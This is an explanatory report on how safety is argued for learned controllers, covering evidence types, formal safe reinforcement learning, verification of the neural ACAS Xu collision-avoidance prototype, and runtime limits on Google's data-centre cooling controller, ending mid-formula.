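# How deployed learned controllers are shown to be safe

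## What a safety argument for a learned controller must show

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. It learns to do this from data or from trial and error, whereas an ordinary controller follows rules written by an engineer. Engineers have used learned controllers in driverless cars, data-centre cooling plants, walking robots and high-altitude balloons. Anyone who wants to use one has to persuade someone else, such as a plant operator, customer or regulator, that it is safe enough. The written case for this is called a safety argument or safety case.

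### Feedback control

In a hot-water tank with an electric heater, a sensor measures the water temperature, and a controller compares the reading with a target of, say, 60°C and turns the heater on when the water is too cool. When somebody runs a bath, cold water flows in, the temperature drops and the controller turns the heater on again, so nobody has to predict the bath. Engineers call the tank and its heater the plant, and the plant and controller together, each responding to the other over time, the closed loop.

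The plant has a state xₜ at time t (here the temperature and the water level), the controller issues a command aₜ, and the next state is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, wₜ), where wₜ stands for disturbances such as the bath. The policy π is the rule for choosing the command, aₜ = π(xₜ). An ordinary thermostat has a policy of two numbers, for example "on below 58°C, off above 62°C". A heating element stays hot for a while after it loses power, so the water keeps warming after the command to stop. A command that looks harmless now can cause trouble a minute later, so a safety argument has to cover the whole run of the loop.

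### What changes when the policy is learned

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a hot-water tank as an example of where this helps. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but the exact relationship is unknown. A learner can find a way to operate the inlet valve that saves energy without being given that relationship.

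The drawback of a learned controller is that nobody specifies its behaviour line by line. A reviewer can compare a thermostat's two numbers with the requirement, but can't check a neural network's weights this way. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) point out that the people involved usually don't know the right action in each state, since finding it is the learner's job. They conclude that reviewers should analyse sequences of steps, because "safe" is hard to define for a single command.

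Training data are also finite. A heater policy trained through mild winters may fail when the inlet water is close to freezing. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) attributes such failures to a difference between the states that occur in training and those that occur in use.

Because a network is easy to retrain, the owner of a learned controller may refit it every month as new data come in, whereas a thermostat may keep its rule for its whole life. After a refit, the earlier test results are, strictly, about a different controller. Jaradat and Graydon (2014) warned in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that changes to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate the evidence for its safety.

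### Claim, reasoning and evidence

A safety argument has a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. The definition in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) ties the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so "this heater controller is safe" is too incomplete to assess. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a much more detailed claim that specifies the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, the controller's authority, and the acceptable level of risk.

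Imrie and colleagues give an example with numeric requirements for a small simulated delivery vehicle trained with RL. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and it must spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could harm its cargo. They also give a figure of 0.1 for the probability of hitting an obstacle. These numbers are modest, but they make it possible to test whether the vehicle meets its requirements.

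The reasoning needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) states that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the inference and in every premise. People who build a safety case tend to look only for support, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that they also search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break the argument if true, and record how they answered each one. For the heater, one defeater is that the temperature sensor could stick.

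### Three kinds of evidence

**Proof under assumptions.** A proof can cover every situation that a mathematical model allows, including those that no test reached. Alshiekh and colleagues worked out such a proof for their tank, which holds 100 litres. Water leaves at 0 to 1 litre a second, and when the valve is open, water enters at 1 to 2 litres a second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

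The method treats this as a game between the controller and its surroundings, here with 602 states, and computes the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation. The result is a filter, called a shield, that blocks any command leading out of those states. In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, so opening the valve at 93 brings the level to 99 at worst, while opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100.

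If a pressure surge pushed 3 litres a second through the valve, opening it with the tank at 93 litres would bring the level to 102 and the tank would overflow, even though every step of the proof was correct. Alshiekh and colleagues built the game so that any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model. Engineers have to take measurements to find out whether the water main does.

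**Tests on samples.** Tests can run on the real plant, with its real sensors and pipes, so they can reveal mistakes in the plant model that a proof relies on. But they cover only a finite set of runs, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 days of operation, a 1,000-day trial would miss it about nine times in ten. The result also applies only to conditions like those of the trial, which is a serious restriction for a policy that may behave differently in unfamiliar states.

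**Some design features limit harm whatever the network does.** A fuse, a speed limiter or a mechanical stop works the same way whether the policy is good or bad. So does runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller when a limit is near. Zheng and colleagues describe the idea as separating capability from authority. The learned part may propose commands, but its power to act on the physical world depends on conditions that something else checks. The evidence then concerns the limiting device, which is usually simple enough to analyse, and it remains valid after retraining as long as the device and the plant stay the same. Limiters reduce performance because they sometimes block harmless commands.

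Most real cases mix all three, and combining them is harder than it looks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against pooling evidence without checking whether the items depend on one another or could fail from a common cause. For example, if a proof and a simulation use the same wrong model of the tank, together they provide little more evidence than either would alone.

### What formal safe reinforcement learning promises

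Formal safe RL is reinforcement learning with a mathematical guarantee that safety constraints hold under stated assumptions. These guarantees vary widely in strength, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into three levels.

Their weakest level includes limits on an average. The designer assigns a cost c to each unsafe moment and requires that the expected total stay within a budget d:

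E[ Σₜ c(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Suppose a safety constraint allows the water to spend an average of one second per day above 90°C. A policy can meet this constraint by overheating the tank for one second every day, or by not overheating it at all for 99 days and then overheating it for 100 seconds on the hundredth.

The strongest level is a limit that holds at every moment. With h(x) defined as the temperature minus 90, the requirement is

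h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0

and a single second above 90°C breaks it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that many algorithms constrain the expected cost and do not, by themselves, guarantee this.

A barrier condition is one way to get the stronger promise. It lets the safety margin shrink by no more than a fixed fraction in each time step. If the limit is 90°C and the fraction is one tenth, water at 80°C may rise to at most 81°C in the next step, and water at 89°C to at most 89.1°C, so the temperature can approach the limit but never cross it. This works only if there is always a command that satisfies the condition and the designer's model predicts the next temperature correctly.

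Probabilistic guarantees lie in between, and their strength depends on the period they cover. Brunke and colleagues define theirs for each time step. If the water stays below the limit with probability 0.999 in each second, independently, the chance of getting through 1,000 seconds without a violation is only about 37 per cent. Kushwaha and Biron give a stricter form, in which the probability applies to the entire run.

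Current papers described as safe RL use both ends of the range. In May 2026, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aimed to keep expected cost below a threshold, while *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imposed the constraint at every time step.

These guarantees all depend on assumptions about the plant. Some methods need a known and fully predictable environment, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). The paper's method learns the plant's behaviour from data and gives a lower bound on the probability that the constraints hold at all times. The bound still needs regularity assumptions, roughly that the plant responds smoothly enough for its past behaviour to help predict its future behaviour. An engineer using such a result has to show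 that the assumptions hold for their particular machine.

### Taking one item of evidence away

A safety case can contain a proof, a thousand test runs and a cut-off switch without making clear which of them the claim depends on. To find out, a reader can leave out one item and check whether the others still support the claim.

Suppose a firm replaces the thermostat on a hot-water tank with a learned controller that heats when electricity is cheap. The firm claims that the stored water never exceeds 100°C, a limit in the draft of Defra's *Approved Document G* (2025), building guidance for England. It has proved that the network outputs "off" for every temperature reading above 65°C. In 1,000 days of tests, the water never overheated. The firm has also fitted a thermal cut-out, a separate switch with its own sensor that disconnects the heater at 85°C until someone resets the switch by hand.

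The claim does not depend on either the proof or the test record, because the cut-out would disconnect the heater even if the network commanded full heat all night. Without the test record, however, nobody would know how often the household will have no hot water in the morning.

Without the cut-out, the claim is hard to support because the proof covers only the network, not the sensor or the relay that switches the heater. If the sensor sticks at 50°C, the network can keep the heater on until the water boils, even though the proof still holds. If the relay sticks closed, the heater stays on even when the network outputs "off". A thousand days of testing is weak evidence that such rare faults won't occur.

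Such a fault killed a ten-month-old girl in Britain, according to the Electrical Safety Council's (2008) report on the inquest. The thermostat on her family's immersion heater failed, boiling water flowed into the cold-water tank, and the tank gave way above her as she slept. The coroner said that up to 3.5 million homes could be at risk from a similar fault. The Council advised fitting a heater or thermostat with a safety cut-out. The thermostat had no learned component and was far simpler than a neural network, but it was still not enough by itself to keep the heater safe.

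Under the draft *Approved Document G*, the system must still contain the hot water safely after any thermostat has failed, and the device that prevents overheating must be additional to the thermostat. Where there is more than one hand-reset cut-out, each should be independent, for example with its own sensor and its own valve. It is just as important that the cut-out is independent of the learned controller. If both read the same sensor, one stuck sensor defeats both, and the cut-out no longer supports the safety claim. Because the safety argument depends on the cut-out, the cut-out also needs evidence of its own, such as product tests against a standard.

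The answer depends on the claim, though. Microbes can grow in water that stays too cool, and a cut-out doesn't prevent this. After it trips, the tank gets even colder. The firm has only the tests and any proof about the network to support the claim "the water stays warm enough". Under the draft guidance, sealed tanks should have at least two independent safety devices besides the thermostat. If either one is taken away, the other may still support the claim, but that doesn't mean neither matters, so the exercise has to cover groups of items as well as single ones.

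### In service, on trial or a prototype

The strength of a safety argument also depends on what the system has done, which the word "deployed" leaves unclear. Engineers use it for a robot that a customer bought, a two-week outdoor experiment, and a network copied onto a laboratory machine for an afternoon.

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded research on learned robot control on a six-level scale. Level 0 means simulation only, Level 1 limited laboratory conditions, Level 2 diverse laboratory conditions, Level 3 confined real-world conditions, Level 4 diverse real-world conditions, and Level 5 use in a commercial product. They admit the grading is partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

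Three plainer terms are enough for most purposes. A prototype has run only in simulation or in a laboratory (Levels 0 to 2). A field trial runs under real operating conditions, but for a limited time or in a limited place (roughly Levels 3 and 4). A system in service does ordinary work day after day. This category covers Level 5 and also any working controller that a company built for its own plant and never sold, which doesn't fit the scale neatly.

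In a field trial, engineers often stand by with a stop button, which limits harm whatever the network does. A clean trial record is therefore evidence about the controller and the engineers together. When the system enters service without those engineers, the safety claim needs something else in their place.

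## Formal proof and the neural version of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks an approaching aircraft, the intruder, and advises which way to turn. The standard version looks up its advice in a large table. Researchers have built a prototype that replaces the table with small neural networks, and this prototype has become one of the most popular test problems for methods that prove properties of neural networks.

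The neural version of ACAS Xu is close to ideal for formal proof. The controller has seven inputs, and each network has only 300 hidden units. The danger is easy to define as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. A few lines of mathematics describe a turning aircraft, and the networks' outputs can be compared with the table. The networks learned by imitating that table rather than by trial and error, so formal safe RL played no part in their training, and the proofs came afterwards.

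### The tables and the 45 networks

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft's paths forward and picks the mildest climb or descent that leaves enough vertical space between them. Any change to these rules can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The newer ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, replaces the rules with an optimisation.

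The designers write a probabilistic model of an encounter, in which the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot reacts after a random delay. They set a large cost for a collision and small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. A computer then works backward from the moment of collision and fills in the expected total cost C of each advisory a in each state s:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

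Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum runs over the next advisories a′. In flight, the system's sensors are imperfect, so it averages the costs over several likely states and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost. A table built this way minimises an expected cost, so it does not rule out every collision.

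The state for horizontal advice consists of the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

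This table is too big for most avionics. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 leaves 120 million states with five scores each, which take up more than 2 GB. Pagetti (2023) gives a larger figure of 4 GB for the tables, and Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, say that embedding the system would take at least 4 GiB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Julian and colleagues trained their network on the 2 GB table, so that is the relevant one here.

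Julian and colleagues used a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which takes up only 2.4 MB. When two advisories have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher, so they penalised errors more heavily in training if they pushed the scores towards a swap. The network's best advisory still differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent of states, or roughly 2.5 million. Yet in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a slightly lower probability of a near collision than the table, 1.27 against 1.55 in 10,000. They think the network's smooth output between grid points may explain this, but caution that their encounters concentrated on near misses.

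The single network was also slow, taking about 100 times as long as a table lookup before the team optimised the code. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how splitting the table among several small networks brought the running time down to that of a lookup. Most proofs concern a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units, and together the networks occupy less than 3 MB.

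### What the standard contains

The neural networks are a prototype. RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, based its *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) on tables. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the logic of ACAS X as an optimised table and mention compressing it with neural networks only as a research direction.

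In their account, formal proof played a minor role in getting the ACAS X family accepted. The developers spent 15 months alternately simulating the system and adjusting it. They drew encounters from statistical models of nine months of US radar tracks, and used stress tests to look for likely failures. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then evaluated the system for nine months in ordinary airspace, which led to further changes in the alerting and tracking software.

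Even the table version is still on its way into service. According to an undated presentation from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, nobody had applied for or received approval under the 2020 equipment order for ACAS Xa. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that FAA equipment orders effective from February 2026 include a radar class designed to support ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes airport-area trials of a system built around ACAS X, and data from those trials will feed into further standards. These trials and preparations concern ACAS X itself, not the 45 networks.

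### What Reluplex proved

The best-known proofs are in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Reluplex is a program that takes a network and a property, such as "if the intruder is close and straight ahead, the network never outputs clear of conflict", and searches for an input that violates the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

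The search is difficult because of the hidden units. Each one computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it either passes its input on (the unit is "on") or outputs zero ("off"). Once every unit's setting is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard method called simplex can complete the search. For example, a toy network might have the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the claim might be that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive, only the first unit is on and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, only the second unit is on and y is still equal to x, which is below zero, so the claim holds.

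With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations to go through. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a unit temporarily break its rule, repairing it later, and splitting into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used it on ten properties. The seven that they describe in most detail came out as follows:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Holds for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
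| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Holds for 1; fails for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead, two variants: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each variant | Both hold for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails |

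The team judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the team planned to retrain the network. Proving the first property took about 110 hours of computing for the 41 networks where it held. The proofs were not fully rigorous because the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors.

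Later tools are much faster. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both set 186 queries about these networks and allowed 116 seconds for each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network breaks a property when its inputs follow a given distribution. Its ACAS Xu test uses one of the original properties, about when the network may output "clear of conflict".

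All these results have the same form. For a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, they establish that

N(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

where N is one network. Avoiding a collision is a statement about the closed loop. With U as the set of near collisions and π as the whole switching arrangement of 45 networks, it requires

xₜ ∉ U for every t ≥ 0, where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

and this has to hold for every permitted starting state x₀.

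A hypothetical controller that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy the property about an intruder directly ahead, because it would never output "clear of conflict". But the aircraft's heading would only wobble by three degrees, and it would fly almost straight into the intruder. The property covers neither how the aircraft moves nor what the next network will advise a second later. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left the step from network outputs to collision avoidance for future work.

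### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined closed-loop safety under assumptions that were as favorable to the networks as they could make them. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft keeps its speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

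Their method rounds the state before it reaches the networks. In the first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. States that round to the same values form a cell and receive the same advisory, so a computer can run the network once for each cell. The method doesn't require reasoning about the network's weights, and it works for a network of any size or type.

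They then used cells to cover all possible near collisions. Four position cells cover the danger zone, and there are 11 ranges of own speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion. These combine to give 1,267,200 starting points for the search.

From each starting point, the search runs backward in time. If the last command was "weak left", for example, the search can calculate exactly where both aircraft must have been a second earlier, because their motion during that second follows simple equations. It then runs the relevant networks on those earlier states, keeps only the ones from which a network would have issued "weak left", and repeats the step from those. If no states remain, no path leads to that collision. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's operating range, it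 has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they halved the cell sizes and searched again. They proved that this process must end by either proving the rounded system safe or finding a failure of the original system.

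For the full range of speeds, the verification usually found failures of the original system within a minute. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. Comparing collision rates with and without the system can hide cases like the second, because a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause some.

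Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the cell size for position and speed. This time the proof succeeded for the rounded system, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The original networks failed again just below that range, with the own aircraft flying at 964.1 ft/s.

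The successful proof has three limits. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 592 knots, and the ACAS X standards, according to Christensen and colleagues, set a maximum ground speed of 600 knots, so almost all of the proved range lies outside the speeds for which the system is meant. Separation is also checked only once a second, although two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Finally, the proof applies to the networks only with the rounding step in front of them, so an operator relying on it would have to fly with that step installed.

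Fixing the speeds makes proof much easier. An earlier study of Horizontal CAS, a simplified open-source system, fixed the own aircraft's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, and needed 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran used the same speeds with the larger ACAS Xu networks and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. The earlier study could allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but Bak and Tran's did not.

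### How many failures simulation found

Bak and Tran also searched for the failures with random simulations. Under the same ideal assumptions, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, each from a random starting state. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 failures on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch. If failures occur independently, about 93 in 100 batches of this second kind would contain none, so a team that ran only one would probably have reported no failures.

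Random runs also missed the more surprising failures. In the same-altitude simulations, the own aircraft flew no faster than 452.3 ft/s in any failure, whereas the backward search found a failure at 881.6 ft/s. With changing vertical separation, the figures were 343.0 and 964.1 ft/s.

Simulation would still have been enough to refute a claim that the networks never cause a collision at equal altitude. It also measures how often failures occur, which the backward search does not. But the rate depends on how the tester picks the starting states, and Bak and Tran picked theirs uniformly over the whole operating range, which is not how aircraft meet in real airspace.

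### Is the fault in the networks or the table?

Bak and Tran called the compression unsafe, but they didn't test the original table on the failure cases they found. The table might have given the same bad advice.

Some evidence points to the networks as the cause. In one failure, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but a network receives them as two numbers at opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes their own networks' errors in horizontal advice. The disagreement that Reluplex found is further evidence.

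Other evidence suggests that some failures come from the table or from the design it shares with the networks. Bak and Tran say that the failure with the slow aircraft might disappear if the system started to give advice at a longer range, and that this would probably mean retraining the networks. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, which included sensor noise, the table had more near collisions than the network. They illustrate one encounter in which the table's advice led to a near collision that the network avoided.

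Replaying each failure with the table in place of the networks would show whether learning caused it. The backward search should also work on a table, since it only needs the controller's advice in each cell. The failures show that the prototype is unsafe, but we won't know how much of the fault came from learning until somebody makes this comparison.

### Giving the disputed regions back to the table

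In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) instead took the table as the definition of correct behaviour and looked only for where the networks depart from it.

Their method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box B, solvers check whether

advisories of the network in B ⊆ advisories of the table in B

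DeepPoly, a tool that overestimates the range of possible network outputs, verifies the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, then work on the rest for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. The system stores every box that fails, along with the matching part of the table. In flight, a small module checks whether the current state falls in a stored box. If so, the system uses the table's advice. Otherwise it uses the network's. This is an unusual form of runtime assurance because the designers work out before flight where the network is unreliable, so the monitor doesn't have to detect this in the air.

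When the table gives different advice at different corners of a box, the network passes if it gives any of those answers. In the other 87 per cent of boxes, the table gives only one answer.

The restrictions are more serious. Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 ft/s, the intruder's speed at 414 ft/s and τ at zero, which left 304,000 boxes to check. Covering all speeds would take nearly 37 billion. They argue that the chosen speeds represent the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft receive similar advice. But many of the failures Bak and Tran found occurred when a slow aircraft met a much faster one, so whether the network and table agree there has to be checked. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) went on to write a safety argument for the ACAS Xu design, based on a draft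 aviation standard for machine learning that was still unpublished.

Christensen and colleagues built a newer version in 2026 without a solver. They trained networks for two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice, and compared them with the table at every grid point. The horizontal system has 40 networks, each checked at 53,792 points. These networks matched the table at 99.65 per cent of the points, and a small lookup table stores the rest. The whole horizontal system needs 4.76 MiB. The vertical system matched at 97.77 per cent of the points and needs 222.83 MiB, almost all of it for the stored exceptions. A poor network would also pass under this scheme, but it would need a longer list of exceptions.

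The system agrees exactly with the table at the grid points and rounds to the nearest point between them, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate and the 2021 method covers whole boxes. The simplified horizontal system also fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range in the ACAS Xu standard would require around 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, about 10,000 times as many as they checked. They present their work as a demonstration of the method.

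In both versions, the check shows where the network can be trusted to copy the table. Without that information, the system couldn't determine when to switch to the stored entries. Christensen and colleagues obtained theirs by exhaustive comparison, so a solver is not essential if the grid is small enough and the system rounds its inputs. The table is harder to do without, because the designers would have no other approved advice to use where the network goes wrong. Neither version proves that the table itself avoids collisions. The evidence for that comes from the simulations and flight tests that persuaded the standards bodies to accept ACAS X.

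## Limits on commands in data-centre cooling

Data-centre engineers usually let a learned controller propose commands and restrict which ones can reach the machinery. They don't usually try to prove anything about the controller's network.

Chillers, cooling towers, pumps and fans carry heat away from the servers in a data centre. If the cooling fails, the servers can slow down, shut off or suffer damage. This is expensive but much less dangerous than a mid-air collision, which probably helps explain why operators have let learned controllers run the cooling in working data centres.

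### From advice to direct control

Google began with a system that only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit. In a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by up to 40 per cent.

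Staff vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, which they found too much work. By 2018, Google had connected the system directly to the plant, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. A person no longer reviewed every command before it took effect, so automatic checks had to replace that review.

Every five minutes, the new system sends a snapshot of the sensor readings to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible combinations. The program discards those in which it has low confidence and those that break constraints written by the data centre's operators. From the rest, it sends the combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the site, where the local control system checks the commands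 against its own constraints and then carries them out.

Gamble and Gao don't give the formulas. A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), does so for a similar algorithm, which DeepMind and Google tested at two commercial sites. Ten networks each predict a measurement, such as the highest water temperature in the next 15 minutes. With μ as the average of their predictions, σ as their standard deviation and u as the limit, a command passes if

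μ + σ ≤ u

If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44°F, a command passes when σ is 0.5 and fails when σ is 1.5.

Luo and colleagues treat Google's own system as reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out because no public primary source confirms this. Either way, it is a learned controller, and its published safeguards don't include a formal proof.

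### Eight mechanisms and a wrong network

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The table sorts them by whether they would still work if the network's predictions were wrong.

| Mechanism | Works if the network is wrong? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Not reliably | The networks' own predictions |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | Partly: limits on commands still work, but limits on future temperatures need a prediction | Correct limits |
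| Continuous monitoring for violations | Yes | Accurate sensors |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Yes | A monitor that reacts in time |
| Smooth transfer during failover | Yes | A plant that can tolerate a gradual change |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Yes | Rules that suit the current conditions |
| Human override | Yes | Somebody noticing the problem |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | Yes, but it addresses lost connections, not bad commands | A working link |

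An episode described by Luo and colleagues suggests that confidence estimates can fail badly. The team first trained its networks on records from the old rule-based controller, which had given many of the same commands throughout. The networks learned to ignore the commands and predict from the plant's state alone. Their predictions fitted the records well, so the usual error score didn't reveal the problem. Ten networks trained on such data could easily agree and still be wrong about the effect of a new command. The team found the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

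The safety argument for Google's system depends mainly on its conventional parts: the local check, the failover and the operators. The system would still have these without the confidence estimate, but if they were removed, it would depend mostly on predictions from the same networks whose mistakes the safeguards are supposed to catch. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the failover or the operators were needed, so outsiders can't judge how much they contributed.

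### The cost of a narrow range

Google restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings. Efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the improvement and planned to widen the range later.

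They don't estimate how much a wider range would have saved. The 40 per cent figure from 2016 can't be used to estimate this, because it is for total cooling energy, while the later figures are for energy per unit of cooling. More data may not explain all of the improvement. Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow during a trial, and they list software fixes and autumn weather as other possible causes.

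### A worked example

Suppose the air reaching the servers in a hall must not exceed 27°C. The learned controller chooses a target temperature, or setpoint, for the air leaving the cooling units, and an ordinary local controller tries to hold it. Engineers restrict the setpoint to 18–24°C and let it change by at most 0.5°C every five minutes. When the hall is busy, the air warms by 4°C on its way to the hottest spot. The setpoint is now 20°C, so the air there is at 24°C.

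The network then develops a fault and outputs a setpoint of 40°C in every cycle. The range check reduces this to 24°C, and the hottest spot would settle at 28°C, one degree over the limit. A maximum setpoint of 23°C would prevent the violation, but it would waste energy whenever the servers are lightly loaded and the air warms less.

The slow heating of the building gives the operators time to deal with the last degree. Suppose the hall has a time constant of 20 minutes, which means that it covers about 63 per cent of any temperature change in that time. If the setpoint jumped straight to 24°C, the temperature after t minutes would be

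T(t) = 28 − 4e^(−t/20)

The air would reach 26°C after 14 minutes and 27°C after 28 minutes. With the rate limit, the setpoint has to climb in eight steps, so the air reaches 26°C after about 34 minutes and 27°C after about 48.

An alarm at 26°C would leave about 14 minutes to act in both cases. If the backup rules take over at the next cycle and lower the setpoint by 0.5°C every five minutes, the temperature peaks at about 26.3°C, within the hall's limit.

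The rate limit also slows correct commands. If the servers suddenly produce more heat and the air warms by 4°C, the controller needs 40 minutes to lower the setpoint by the same amount. Engineers therefore have to choose a rate slow enough to limit the harm from a faulty network and fast enough for the largest change in load they expect.

### Two early experiments

Google researchers had tested similar limits on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a controller learned how fans and water valves affect the air by varying them at random for three hours. It used a simple linear model instead of a neural network. The next command for each fan or valve was

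aₜ₊₁ = max(a_min, min(a_max, aₜ + v))

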